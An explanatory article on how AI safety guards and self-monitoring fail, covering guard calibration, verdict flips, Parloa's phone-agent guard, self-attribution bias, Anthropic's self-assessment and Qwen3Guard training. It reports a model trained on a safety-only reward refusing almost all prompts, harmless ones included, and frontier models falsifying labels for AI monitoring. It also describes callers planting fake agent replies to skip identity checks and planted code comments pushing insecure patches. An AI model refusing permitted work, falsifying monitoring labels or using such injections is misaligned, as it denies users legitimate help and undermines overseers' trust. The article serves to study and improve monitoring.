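ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|

Band *m* contains n<sub>m</sub> of the N verdicts. Suppose one band has 80 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, of which 60 (75%) are right, and another has 20 verdicts with an average confidence of 60%, of which 12 (60%) are right. The first band has a gap of 20 points and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.8 × 20 = 16 points.

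The guards' average expected calibration error (ECE) on assistants' replies ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Most of the guards were overconfident, often giving more than 90% confidence to verdicts that were wrong far more than 10% of the time. An operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of the errors.

Liu and colleagues then tested guard models on ten assistants' replies to jailbreak attempts and calculated the results separately for each assistant. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 91.2 on replies from Starling but 60.0 on replies from Llama 2. WildGuard's F1 ranged from 80.0 to 94.5, and its ECE was 9.2% on replies from Qwen and 37.3% on replies from Koala.

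One suggestion is that guards trained on a single model's replies do worse with other models. WildGuard and two HarmBench guards, all trained on replies from a wider range of models, generally did better across the ten assistants, which supports this. But the original Llama Guard, which was trained on replies from Llama models, had its lowest F1 on Llama 2.

Part of the variation may come from the test. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's replies. If Llama 2 refused more often than the other assistants, fewer of its replies were harmful. F1 falls when harmful replies are rarer, even if the guard is equally good. The assistants also wrote different content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. Still, it gives an operator a reason to recheck the guard's threshold after replacing the assistant.

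In another experiment, they controlled the content of the assistant's reply by replacing it with a single space, then had three generations of Llama Guard judge it. An empty reply is harmless whatever the user asked. After a harmless request, the guards gave "safe" an average probability of 62% to 63%. After a harmful one, the average fell to 29.0% for the original Llama Guard, 21.5% for Llama Guard 2 and 16.4% for Llama Guard 3.

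The request changed the verdict on the reply, which shows that asking a guard to judge one speaker doesn't stop the other speaker's words from affecting the answer. The guards may have relied on the request only because the reply was empty. But if the same thing happens with ordinary replies, a guard could flag a correct refusal because the request was harmful.

### How often added text flips a verdict

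Text that neither the user nor the assistant wrote can change a verdict too. When She et al. added Wikipedia passages to the input of five guards, the guards' verdicts flipped an average of 10.9% of the time on requests and 8.4% on replies.

The flip rates varied between guards, from 3% to 24% on requests and from 5% to 15% on replies. All 6,795 requests were harmful, so the researchers could also count misses. The miss rate rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points, so most of the flips on requests were new errors. The replies had no ground-truth labels, so their 8.4% flip rate could include any mixture of errors and corrections.

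A guard that was stable when judging requests was not always stable when judging replies, and vice versa. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on requests but the lowest of the three Llama Guards on replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the team prompted to act as a guard, was among the most stable on requests and the least stable on replies. One document was enough to cause most of the instability. The flip rate of gpt-oss-20b on replies was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight.

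The flip rate also depended on which assistant had written the reply, and the assistants that caused the most flips varied by guard. Replies from Gemma 7B gave Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 their lowest flip rates but gave gpt-oss-20b its highest. Instructions to ignore the documents slightly reduced flips on replies for all five guards. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason reduced its flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies.

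An assistant's earlier reply also adds text to the guard's input, so it could plausibly cause similar flips. But unlike a Wikipedia passage, a reply that complies or refuses implies a judgment about whether the assistant should help. The 8.4% therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of an earlier reply, which might be larger or smaller.

### One dialogue with two earlier replies

Suppose a user writes, "My flatmate left her phone unlocked. Where do I look to see who she's been texting behind my back?" In one version of the dialogue, the assistant tells him to open her messages and sort them by date. In another, it says it can't help him read her private messages. In both, his next message is "How do I mark them as unread again?"

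The guard has to judge that last message, which is an ordinary question about a phone when read alone. But the first message shows that he wants to hide his snooping, so the correct verdict is "unsafe" in both versions. If the guard flags the message only after the refusal, the assistant's helpful reply in the other version has led it to treat the snooping as acceptable.

A small change to the opening tests for the opposite error. He writes, "My flatmate's driving and wants me to read out her texts. Where do I look?" The rest of the dialogue stays the same, including the refusal in the second version, which is now a mistake. The last message is harmless in both versions, so if the guard flags it only after the refusal, it has treated the refusal as evidence that the request was harmful.

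| Opening message | Earlier reply | Correct verdict on the last message | Error if the guard follows the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snooping on a flatmate | Helps | Unsafe | Miss |
| Snooping on a flatmate | Declines | Unsafe | None |
| Reading texts out for a driver | Helps | Safe | None |
| Reading texts out for a driver | Declines | Safe | False alarm |

This test is fair only if the opening message makes the user's purpose clear. If the message were ambiguous, a user who continued after a refusal would be showing slight evidence of bad intent, and the guard might reasonably change its verdict.

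As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have swapped the assistant's replies and measured how a guard's verdicts change. The closest result, from *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), is that assistants complied with the same ambiguous request 57.8% of the time after an invented earlier refusal and 81.0% after an invented acceptance. Guards are usually built from similar language models, so they may share some of this tendency, but training them to classify conversations instead of continuing them could weaken it.

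Another way to measure the effect is to run the same guard on the whole dialogue and then on the user's messages alone. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues ran a similar comparison on single exchanges, where two guards caught fewer harmful cases when they could read the reply. For longer dialogues, the closest experiment is in *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026), which removed the assistant's messages to save computation. Kim fine-tuned three guards on full conversations, then fine-tuned separate copies on the user's messages alone, arranged as a hyphenated list, a numbered list or lines of Python code. The table shows the percentage of attacks each version caught on SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn jailbreak attempts, averaged over three training runs.

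| Guard | Full dialogue | User only, hyphens | User only, numbers | User only, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

Removing the assistant's messages lowered recall for Llama Guard and Nemotron in every format. Qwen3Guard's recall rose by almost 39 points with hyphens but fell with numbers or code. Replacing hyphens with numbers cut its recall by 60 points, though the messages were the same. So the layout mattered at least as much as removing the assistant's messages.

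Kim retrained each copy on a different kind of input, which makes the results harder to interpret. The training used only 779 conversations, and results varied a lot between runs. For example, Nemotron's recall with hyphens ranged from 42.6% to 90.1%. The main test also doesn't report false alarms, so some of the high recall could come from flagging nearly everything. Kim acknowledges that without the assistant's messages, a guard can't detect when the assistant has begun to comply.

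There is only indirect evidence that a guard might treat an assistant's wrongful compliance with a request as a precedent. Assistants follow what appear to be their own precedents, and a reassuring sentence can get a harmful reply past some guards. It is reasonable to expect that an earlier reply could sway a susceptible guard in a similar way, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

There is less evidence that guards treat a refusal as proof of harm. When Zhou and colleagues made refusals sound dangerous, neither of the two deployed guards changed more than 1.2% of its correct verdicts, but the guards were judging the refusal itself, not the user's request. Lin and colleagues found that reading the reply made almost no difference to how well their classifier recognised toxic first messages, though they had expected refusals to help.

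One result from Liu and colleagues suggests how the error could happen. Changing the user's message from blank to the single word "unsafe" lowered the probability that Llama Guard 3 gave to "safe" from 90.5% to 53.1%, and lowered the original Llama Guard's from 75.5% to 18.2%. Refusals often contain words like "unsafe" or "harmful", so a guard that reacts to such words might raise its estimate of the user's risk after a refusal. This is still a guess, because the experiment tested the word alone in a user's message, not within an assistant's reply.

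### Marking the assistant's turns as trusted

Developers can also influence how much weight a guard gives to the assistant's replies. *Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) describes a guard that Parloa built for its AI phone agents. The guard reads the full conversation every time the caller speaks. When Parloa tested an agent that collects payments, callers got around earlier protections by putting fake agent replies into their own messages, or by posing as supervisors partway through the call to skip the identity check.

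Parloa's software converts the conversation into XML, a text format that uses tags to label each part. It marks the agent's replies and short summaries of system events as trusted, and the caller's words as untrusted. It also neutralises any characters in the caller's message that could work as tags, so a fake agent reply still appears as the caller's words. If a caller claims to have passed an identity check, the guard can look for the check in the trusted history, and if it isn't there, the claim is probably false.

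According to Luque Pérez, the guard detected 11.6 percentage points more role-switching attacks with this format than with JSON. The comparison changed both the format and the trust marks, so the marks may account for only part of the gain. On 1,803 labelled conversations, the guard had 97.4% precision and 91.2% recall, but it flagged 4.7% of legitimate callers. Role switching remained its weakest category, at 88.8%. Most of the remaining misses involved callers who mentioned a supposed earlier action in ordinary language. All these figures come from the company's own tests.

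Parloa also found that the guard sometimes started acting as the agent when it received the transcript as a live chat. Putting the instructions and the whole transcript into one message separated the guard clearly from the conversation. This removed the confusion and cut spurious content-filter triggers by 71%, even before Parloa added the trust marks.

The trust marks establish who wrote each message but not whether the agent was right, and Parloa has published no test of what happens when the agent is wrong. Judging from the design, the marks protect the guard against the caller's lies but could make it more likely to accept the agent's mistakes. Suppose a caller gives the wrong date of birth, and the agent mistakenly replies, "Thanks, you're verified." The caller then asks for the Social Security number on file. When the guard checks the history, it finds the confirmation in a message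 marked as trusted.

A trusted system event might prevent this. If the event records that the identity check failed, the guard has two trusted statements that contradict each other, and the published design doesn't specify which takes precedence. If the event records only that the agent ran the check, as in Parloa's example of a summary, it doesn't contradict the agent.

The opposite mistake could harm an honest caller. Suppose she passes the check but the agent tells her she failed. When she says, "I've already been verified," her true statement contradicts a message the guard trusts, so the guard may flag her as an attacker.

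Parloa's other protections might not catch either mistake. A separate filter checks the agent's replies for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, but "Thanks, you're verified" contains none of these. One possible improvement would be to mark the agent's messages as authentic but unconfirmed, and reserve the trusted mark for recorded results such as "identity check failed".

Anthropic has taken almost the opposite approach with a classifier that approves or blocks an AI agent's actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (requests to run software or fetch information), but not the agent's messages or the tools' outputs. A mistaken "you're verified" from the agent therefore can't make it more likely to approve an action. But if the same design screened the phone call, its input would show that the agent had run an identity check, but not whether the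 caller had passed.

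## Guards that share a model or training data with the assistant

A guard that never reads the assistant's replies can still repeat the assistant's errors if the two share weights or training data. The overlap is greatest when the assistant judges its own conversation. A fresh copy of the same model, used as the guard, has the same weights but took no part in the conversation. Developers may also fine-tune a guard from the assistant's base model, or train it on labels that a related model wrote.

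### When the assistant rates its own work

Suppose a user asks for a reference letter from a landlord who never existed, and the assistant writes it. If a follow-up message asks the assistant whether the conversation was safe, the correct answer implies that its last reply was a mistake. Khullar and colleagues studied questions of this kind and found self-attribution bias, in which a model tends to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation's layout implies that the model took it.

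They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the paper's own count, though it names eleven). The models rated actions in three layouts:

- Fresh context: the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest that the model took it.
- Previous turn: the action appears in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model produces the action and the rating in a single response.

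The researchers also varied where the action came from. In on-policy tests, the model rated its own output. In off-policy tests, it rated text from another source, which the researchers could insert into an assistant message as though the model had written it.

Two of the datasets involved code. In the first, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the project's own tests showed which patches worked. In the second, the researchers planted code comments, disguised as maintainers' notes, with instructions to use insecure practices. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, then asked models to rate the security risk or decide whether to approve the patch. Two other datasets covered computer use. One had 200 scenarios, half of them about phishing or scams, and the other simulated a company in which an assistant with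 email access could leak confidential documents.

The table shows how well ratings separated working patches from failing ones when GPT-5 had written the code.

| Model giving the rating | Layout | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rating its own code | Fresh context | 0.99 |
| GPT-5, rating its own code | Previous turn | 0.92 |
| GPT-5, rating its own code | Same turn | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rating GPT-5's code | Previous turn | 0.99 |

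In a fresh context, GPT-5 rated the failing patch above the working one in about one pair in 100, an AUROC of 0.99. When it rated code it had just written, this rose to eight or 11 pairs in 100. Its ratings rose much more for failing patches than for working ones, so the bias was strongest on the patches a monitor most needs to catch. The AUROC of 0.99 suggests that most failing patches were easy to recognise, and the AUROC could fall by more or less on harder code.

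In one of the security tests, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. A fivefold increase could be a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would have very different consequences for an operator. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

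Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues presented the same insecure patches in a fresh context and told the model that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. A model's average ratings in these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The effect came from the action appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output.

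In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when models rated their own patches and often disappeared when they rated another model's patches in the same position, so the layout alone doesn't explain it either. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own output in some way. But ratings also shifted in the 200 computer-use scenarios, none of which the tested models had generated, so an inserted action can be enough to produce some bias, at least outside coding.

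When the researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, the bias neither rose nor fell consistently. Longer reasoning weakened it in some cases, perhaps because the final rating then depended less directly on what the model had just written.

These experiments used short, simple tasks involving code and tools, not long chats or agents that work for many turns and periodically compress their history. The researchers also excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, so the computer-use results cover only cases where the model accepted this. In a chat, the nearest equivalent to a bad patch is a reply that wrongly complies. A similar bias there would make the assistant miss its own errors more often than other harm, but the size of the effect in code can't be used to estimate its size in conversation.

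### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic uses the previous-turn layout on a large scale to look for misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a brief assessment, which covers:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
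- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence

The user sees none of this, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. The system has run since June 2026 and covers a large part of Claude's traffic.

The main practical advantage of self-assessment is that it takes less computation. As a language model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for each new token. Self-assessment reuses this cache. If a conversation is 5,000 tokens long, the instruction to assess it is 50 and the assessment is 10, Claude has to process only 60 new tokens, whereas a copy of the model in a fresh context would have to process all 5,060.

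*অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, reports that Claude's self-assessment uses about ten extra tokens per check and adds less than 2% more computation. Ten tokens are too few for a one-sentence explanation, so this is presumably the figure for a conversation that Claude doesn't flag. The newspaper compares it with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic safeguard, which matches the 2025 pair of classifiers. Anthropic's later probe and two-stage design needs far less computation than that pair, so self-assessment isn't the only option that adds little computation.

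Khullar and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, had warned seven months earlier that follow-up questions are tempting because they are simple and can share the assistant's cache, but probably make monitoring worse. Both papers cite an earlier technique in which a model "confesses" to its own failures. Zhang and colleagues list it among the work they build on, while Khullar and colleagues give it as an example of monitoring that implies the model is the author.

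The bias might be weaker in self-assessment for two reasons. Claude is mainly judging whether the user wanted something harmful, rather than whether its own code is any good. Anthropic also appears to have trained Claude for the task, while Khullar and colleagues used models with no special training in judging themselves. Prothom Alo reports that when Anthropic's researchers left examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data, the system still detected 90% of such threats. This suggests that Claude learned more than a list of known harms, but it doesn't show how well Claude judges conversations in which it gave the wrong reply.

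Zhang and colleagues tested the system on Claude Fable 5 by comparing it with a stronger classifier that follows written instructions. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that this classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. High-priority conversations may also be the most blatant, which would make them easier to recognise.

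The overall figure combines conversations in which Claude refused with those in which it complied, so it could hide a much higher miss rate among Claude's own errors. Each assessment records whether Claude refused, so Anthropic could calculate a miss rate for each group. A much higher miss rate after compliance would be consistent with self-attribution bias. But the requests Claude answers may be harder to judge, so researchers would still need to test the same conversations in a fresh context.

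### Agreement between related classifiers

Comparing a classifier with a stronger one can reveal only the errors on which the two differ. If both label a harmful conversation safe, the comparison counts their shared mistake as a correct verdict. Anthropic usually builds its classifiers from Claude models, so the stronger classifier is probably related to the model it is checking.

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the reference classifier catches 800 of them. Self-assessment flags 624 of those, which gives the published agreement of 78%. Its true recall depends on the 200 that the reference classifier missed:

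| Of the 200 that the reference missed, self-assessment catches | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 62.4% |
| Half | 78% | 72.4% |
| All | 78% | 82.4% |

Such a test can also count correct self-assessments as errors. If the reference classifier's labels define which conversations are harmless, a model that correctly flags harm the classifier missed is recorded as raising a false alarm.

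Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of screening do not share all their blind spots. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, and that finding it helped the company improve its other classifiers. Prothom Alo gives an example from August, when the system identified more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual exploitation linked to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. Because self-assessment caught these cases, they don't show how much harm gets past both Claude and the other classifiers. The overlap that Yang found between two Claude-based judges gives reason to expect that some does.

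Anthropic uses the assessments for offline review and relies on its real-time safeguards to block replies. A false alarm is therefore less serious for the user, although Anthropic may keep the flagged conversation for investigation. The number of false alarms still matters, because a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 wrong flags from ten million harmless conversations. That is far too many for people to read closely, so the priority scores largely determine what reviewers see.

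Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system can miss harm, especially when users deliberately try to get around it. The shared context may make this worse. If a user persuades Claude to write a scam message by claiming it is for a fraud-awareness course, Claude reads the same claim when it assesses the conversation and may be misled again.

Zhang and colleagues also expect self-assessment to improve with each new model, because the model that talks to the user also judges the conversation. That is an advantage over a small guard that falls behind the assistant it screens. But the assistant and its judge still share the same weights after every upgrade, so greater ability alone doesn't make their errors independent.

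### A fresh copy of the same model

Moving the transcript to a fresh context removes the implied authorship, but the judge is still reading text written by an identical model. This can lead to self-preference, in which a model favours its own text. Khullar and colleagues review earlier research which found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this ability to a preference for it. Another study suggested that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which tends to include their own.

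Researchers measure self-preference by comparing a model's ratings of its own answers with its ratings of other answers. A difference may be justified, because a strong model's answers may be better. They measure self-attribution bias by keeping the answer the same and changing only its apparent author, so any change in the rating is a bias. In the landlord example, a fresh context would prevent self-attribution bias, but the judge might still rate the forged letter favorably because its wording resembles the judge's own.

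Even so, a model doesn't necessarily fail as a judge when it fails as an assistant. The strongest evidence comes from BELLS, a benchmark for systems that monitor AI misuse. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, its developers at the French AI safety centre CeSIA report that models often answer requests they classify as harmful. The researchers gave each request to a model and separately asked it whether the request was harmful. They called a model incoherent when it answered a request it had classified as harmful or refused one it had classified as harmless.

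Claude 3.7 Sonnet was incoherent on about 30% of the prompts, and Mistral Large and Grok-2 on more than 50%. Since the measure combines both kinds of mismatch, the share of prompts that a model answered despite calling them harmful may be lower. Some mismatches may also be reasonable, because the dataset includes borderline requests and an assistant can sometimes give a safe answer to a question that sounds harmful.

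Models in BELLS could often recognise harm in requests that they still answered, which suggests that a guard with the same weights as the assistant doesn't inherit all of its errors. For example, a jailbreak that works by giving the assistant new instructions may be less effective when the model only has to classify the text. But BELLS tested single requests, so it doesn't show whether a fresh copy of the model would recognise harm in a long conversation that contains the model's own helpful replies.

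A related guard may also be better than an unrelated one because it is more capable. When the BELLS team asked general-purpose models to classify prompts as harmful or benign, the models outperformed specialised products such as Lakera Guard, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded harmful requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware. The comparison is somewhat unfair because some of these products were designed to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful subjects. The team ran most of the tests in early 2025.

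A guard's ability to detect harmful requests can matter more than its independence from the assistant. Suppose an assistant wrongly complies with 100 harmful requests. A fresh copy of the assistant, used as a guard, misses 10% of harmful requests in general but 40% of those the assistant complied with, so 40 get through. An unrelated filter misses 60% of harmful requests whether or not the assistant complied, so 60 get through. The copy provides better protection even though its errors are correlated with the assistant's and the filter's are not.

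### A guard from the same base model

Fine-tuning can make a guard's errors differ to some extent from those of a related assistant. The assistant is trained to help users and the guard to apply a list of harm categories, and training on harmful replies can teach the guard to recognise the assistant's mistakes. But both start with the same knowledge of language. If neither has learned that a slang term refers to a drug, the assistant may explain how to obtain it and the guard may classify the exchange as safe. Fine-tuning will correct this only if the guard's training data includes the term.

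Qwen3Guard shows how much a guard and an assistant can have in common. Its developers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which are themselves assistants, to classify conversations. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the training set contained more than 1.19 million examples, some written by people and others by models. Other Qwen models helped write, label and translate these examples.

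The Qwen team needed harmful replies to train the guard, but models with safety training rarely produced them, so the team generated many with Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which lacks that training. A base model produces plenty of obviously harmful replies, but it may not make the same mistakes as a finished assistant. When an assistant wrongly complies, it may do so politely, add a warning and omit some details. A guard trained mostly on cruder examples could be worse at recognising these subtler errors. The team also collected replies from other sources, including several reasoning models, which should reduce this problem.

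The team generated pairs of similar requests with different labels to keep the guard from relying on superficial cues. One pair consists of a request for how to make a bomb and a request for how to make a cake, so the guard can't learn to treat "make" as a dangerous word. This helps with cues the developers anticipate, but it won't correct the guard's mistakes about what is harmful if the models that create the pairs make the same mistakes.

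### How model-written labels pass errors on

The Qwen team used several Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, to label unlabelled examples and combined their verdicts by voting. It used a small set of human labels as a reference. On a human-labelled set, the combined verdicts had an F1 score above 0.9.

That is a good score, but it allows many errors. If precision and recall were both 90%, then for every 1,000 harmful examples, the process would label about 100 of them safe and about 100 harmless examples unsafe. If those errors were scattered at random, the guard could still learn the right rule from the other examples, but if most of them involved the same kind of harm, it would learn that this kind of harm is safe.

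Voting removes random errors much better than shared ones. Suppose three models each mislabel 10% of examples. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on only 2.8% of examples. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong on 10%, and the unanimous vote will make those labels look especially reliable.

The team then used disagreement to find examples for its "controversial" category. It split the data in two and trained two versions of the guard on each half, one with a larger share of safe examples and the other with a larger share of unsafe ones, which made one version more lenient than the other. Both then judged the half they hadn't seen, and the team marked an example as controversial if their verdicts conflicted. This is a sensible way to find borderline cases, but two versions of the same guard won't disagree about a type of harm that neither recognises,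 so such an example would keep its "safe" label.

In a final step, the team used Qwen3-32B as a teacher to correct the remaining labels. The four-billion-parameter guard improved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points of F1 across the English tests, depending on the type of text and how it treated controversial cases. Since the labels in those tests came from outside the process, the gain is evidence that the teacher removed some real mistakes. The teacher was less likely to remove mistakes common to the Qwen family. OpenAI used a similar split to look for mislabelled examples in its early moderation data, but had people audit the results, which made shared errors more likely to be found.

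A model can also mislabel data deliberately. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 in which frontier models from several developers misbehaved, including by falsifying labels for AI monitoring. A guard trained on such labels could learn errors even if the labelling model knew the correct answers. Nothing suggests that this happened with Qwen3Guard.

### When the guard's verdict becomes the reward

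The Qwen team also used its guard, Qwen3Guard, to train an assistant, Qwen3-4B, through reinforcement learning. In this method, the assistant writes several replies to a prompt, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. In the first version, a reply's reward was 1 if the guard judged both the assistant's written reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

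The assistant learned to refuse almost everything. When it answered without written reasoning, its refusal rate on the test prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the rate covers all of them, the assistant refused at least 135 harmless prompts. The guard's verdicts may all have been correct, because a refusal is safe text. But the reward had no penalty for being unhelpful, so training made the assistant's wrong refusals much more common.

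The second version added a separate model, WorldPM, to score helpfulness. The reward for a reply was:

- the lower of −10 and the WorldPM score, if the guard judged the reply or its reasoning unsafe
- the lower of −5 and the WorldPM score, if the guard judged the reply a refusal
- the WorldPM score in all other cases

This reduced refusals to 5.3%, while the share of replies that WildGuard classified as safe rose from 64.7% before training to 98.1%. The assistant's win rate on a general test of answer quality also rose slightly, from 9.5% to 10.7%. The assistant had evidently learned to answer many harmful prompts acceptably without refusing outright.

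But the second reward makes the guard's misses more dangerous. Suppose a harmful reply gets a helpfulness score of 2. If the guard detects the harm, the reward is −10, which is worse than the −5 for refusing. If the guard misses it, the reward is 2, and training favours the harmful reply over a refusal. Under the first reward, a missed harmful reply and a refusal both earned 1, so training favoured neither.

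The way the team selected training prompts could have hidden such mistakes. They generated eight replies to each prompt and discarded the prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, because the assistant couldn't learn from them which replies to prefer. If the guard made those judgements and judged eight harmful replies to a prompt safe, the team would have discarded that prompt, and training would have done nothing directly to correct the assistant's behaviour on it.

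The team used WildGuard and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 for the final evaluation instead of Qwen3Guard, to avoid rewarding the assistant for exploiting the guard it was trained with. Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 is closely related to a model that helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, so it may share some of the guard's errors. It was still the stricter judge, rating 86.5% of the replies safe after the assistant was trained with the second reward, almost 12 percentage points fewer than WildGuard. This gap shows how much a reported safety rate can depend on the judge, but it isn't evidence that the assistant had learned to exploit the guard, because the two judges already differed by 17 points before the training.

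Anthropic also uses its own models to grade Claude's responses in safety evaluations, with human review as a check. To find mistakes that the grader shares with Claude, the reviewers must also see responses that the grader has passed.

### Fresh contexts, other models and on-policy tests

Putting the transcript into a fresh context is the remedy with the most direct evidence. It raised GPT-5's AUROC on its own code from 0.92 or 0.89 to 0.99, with no new model or further training. The software can put the whole transcript inside a single message, as Parloa's does, so that none of it looks like the judge's own earlier output. However, a fresh context loses the cache. The BELLS team acknowledges that a second model call can add substantially to the computation, though an operator could save money by rereading only some conversations.

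A fresh context can't correct a mistake that comes from the weights. An operator can instead choose a guard from another model family, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In the coding tests by Khullar and colleagues, models were much less biased when judging other models' work. Yet in Yang's study, judges from different companies still shared many of their misses. A guard from a different developer therefore reduces favouritism towards the assistant more reliably than it compensates for gaps in knowledge that most language models share.

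A guard can also combine the votes of several models. The BELLS team's combination of GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 had a detection rate of 94%, compared with 90% for the best of the three alone. Only GPT-4o had a lower false-positive rate than the combination. The test had only 100 prompts, some of them harmless, so the improvement is fewer than four extra detections. The team describes the result as preliminary.

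Operators should test any guard on replies from the assistant it will screen, in the layout the software will use. A standard collection of harmful replies from other models can make a self-monitoring assistant look much better than it is. Suppose a developer finds that blocking every action with a risk rating of at least 6 catches 90% of harmful actions in such a collection. If the assistant rates its own harmful actions two points lower, those that should have scored 6 or 7 will pass. The developer would not know this, because the test included none of the assistant's own actions.

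An on-policy test should also separately report the guard's recall on cases where the assistant complied but should have refused, using labels from people or an unrelated model. Developers have to repeat the test whenever they replace the assistant. With self-assessment, an upgrade changes both the replies and the model that judges them, so the old error rate and threshold may no longer hold.
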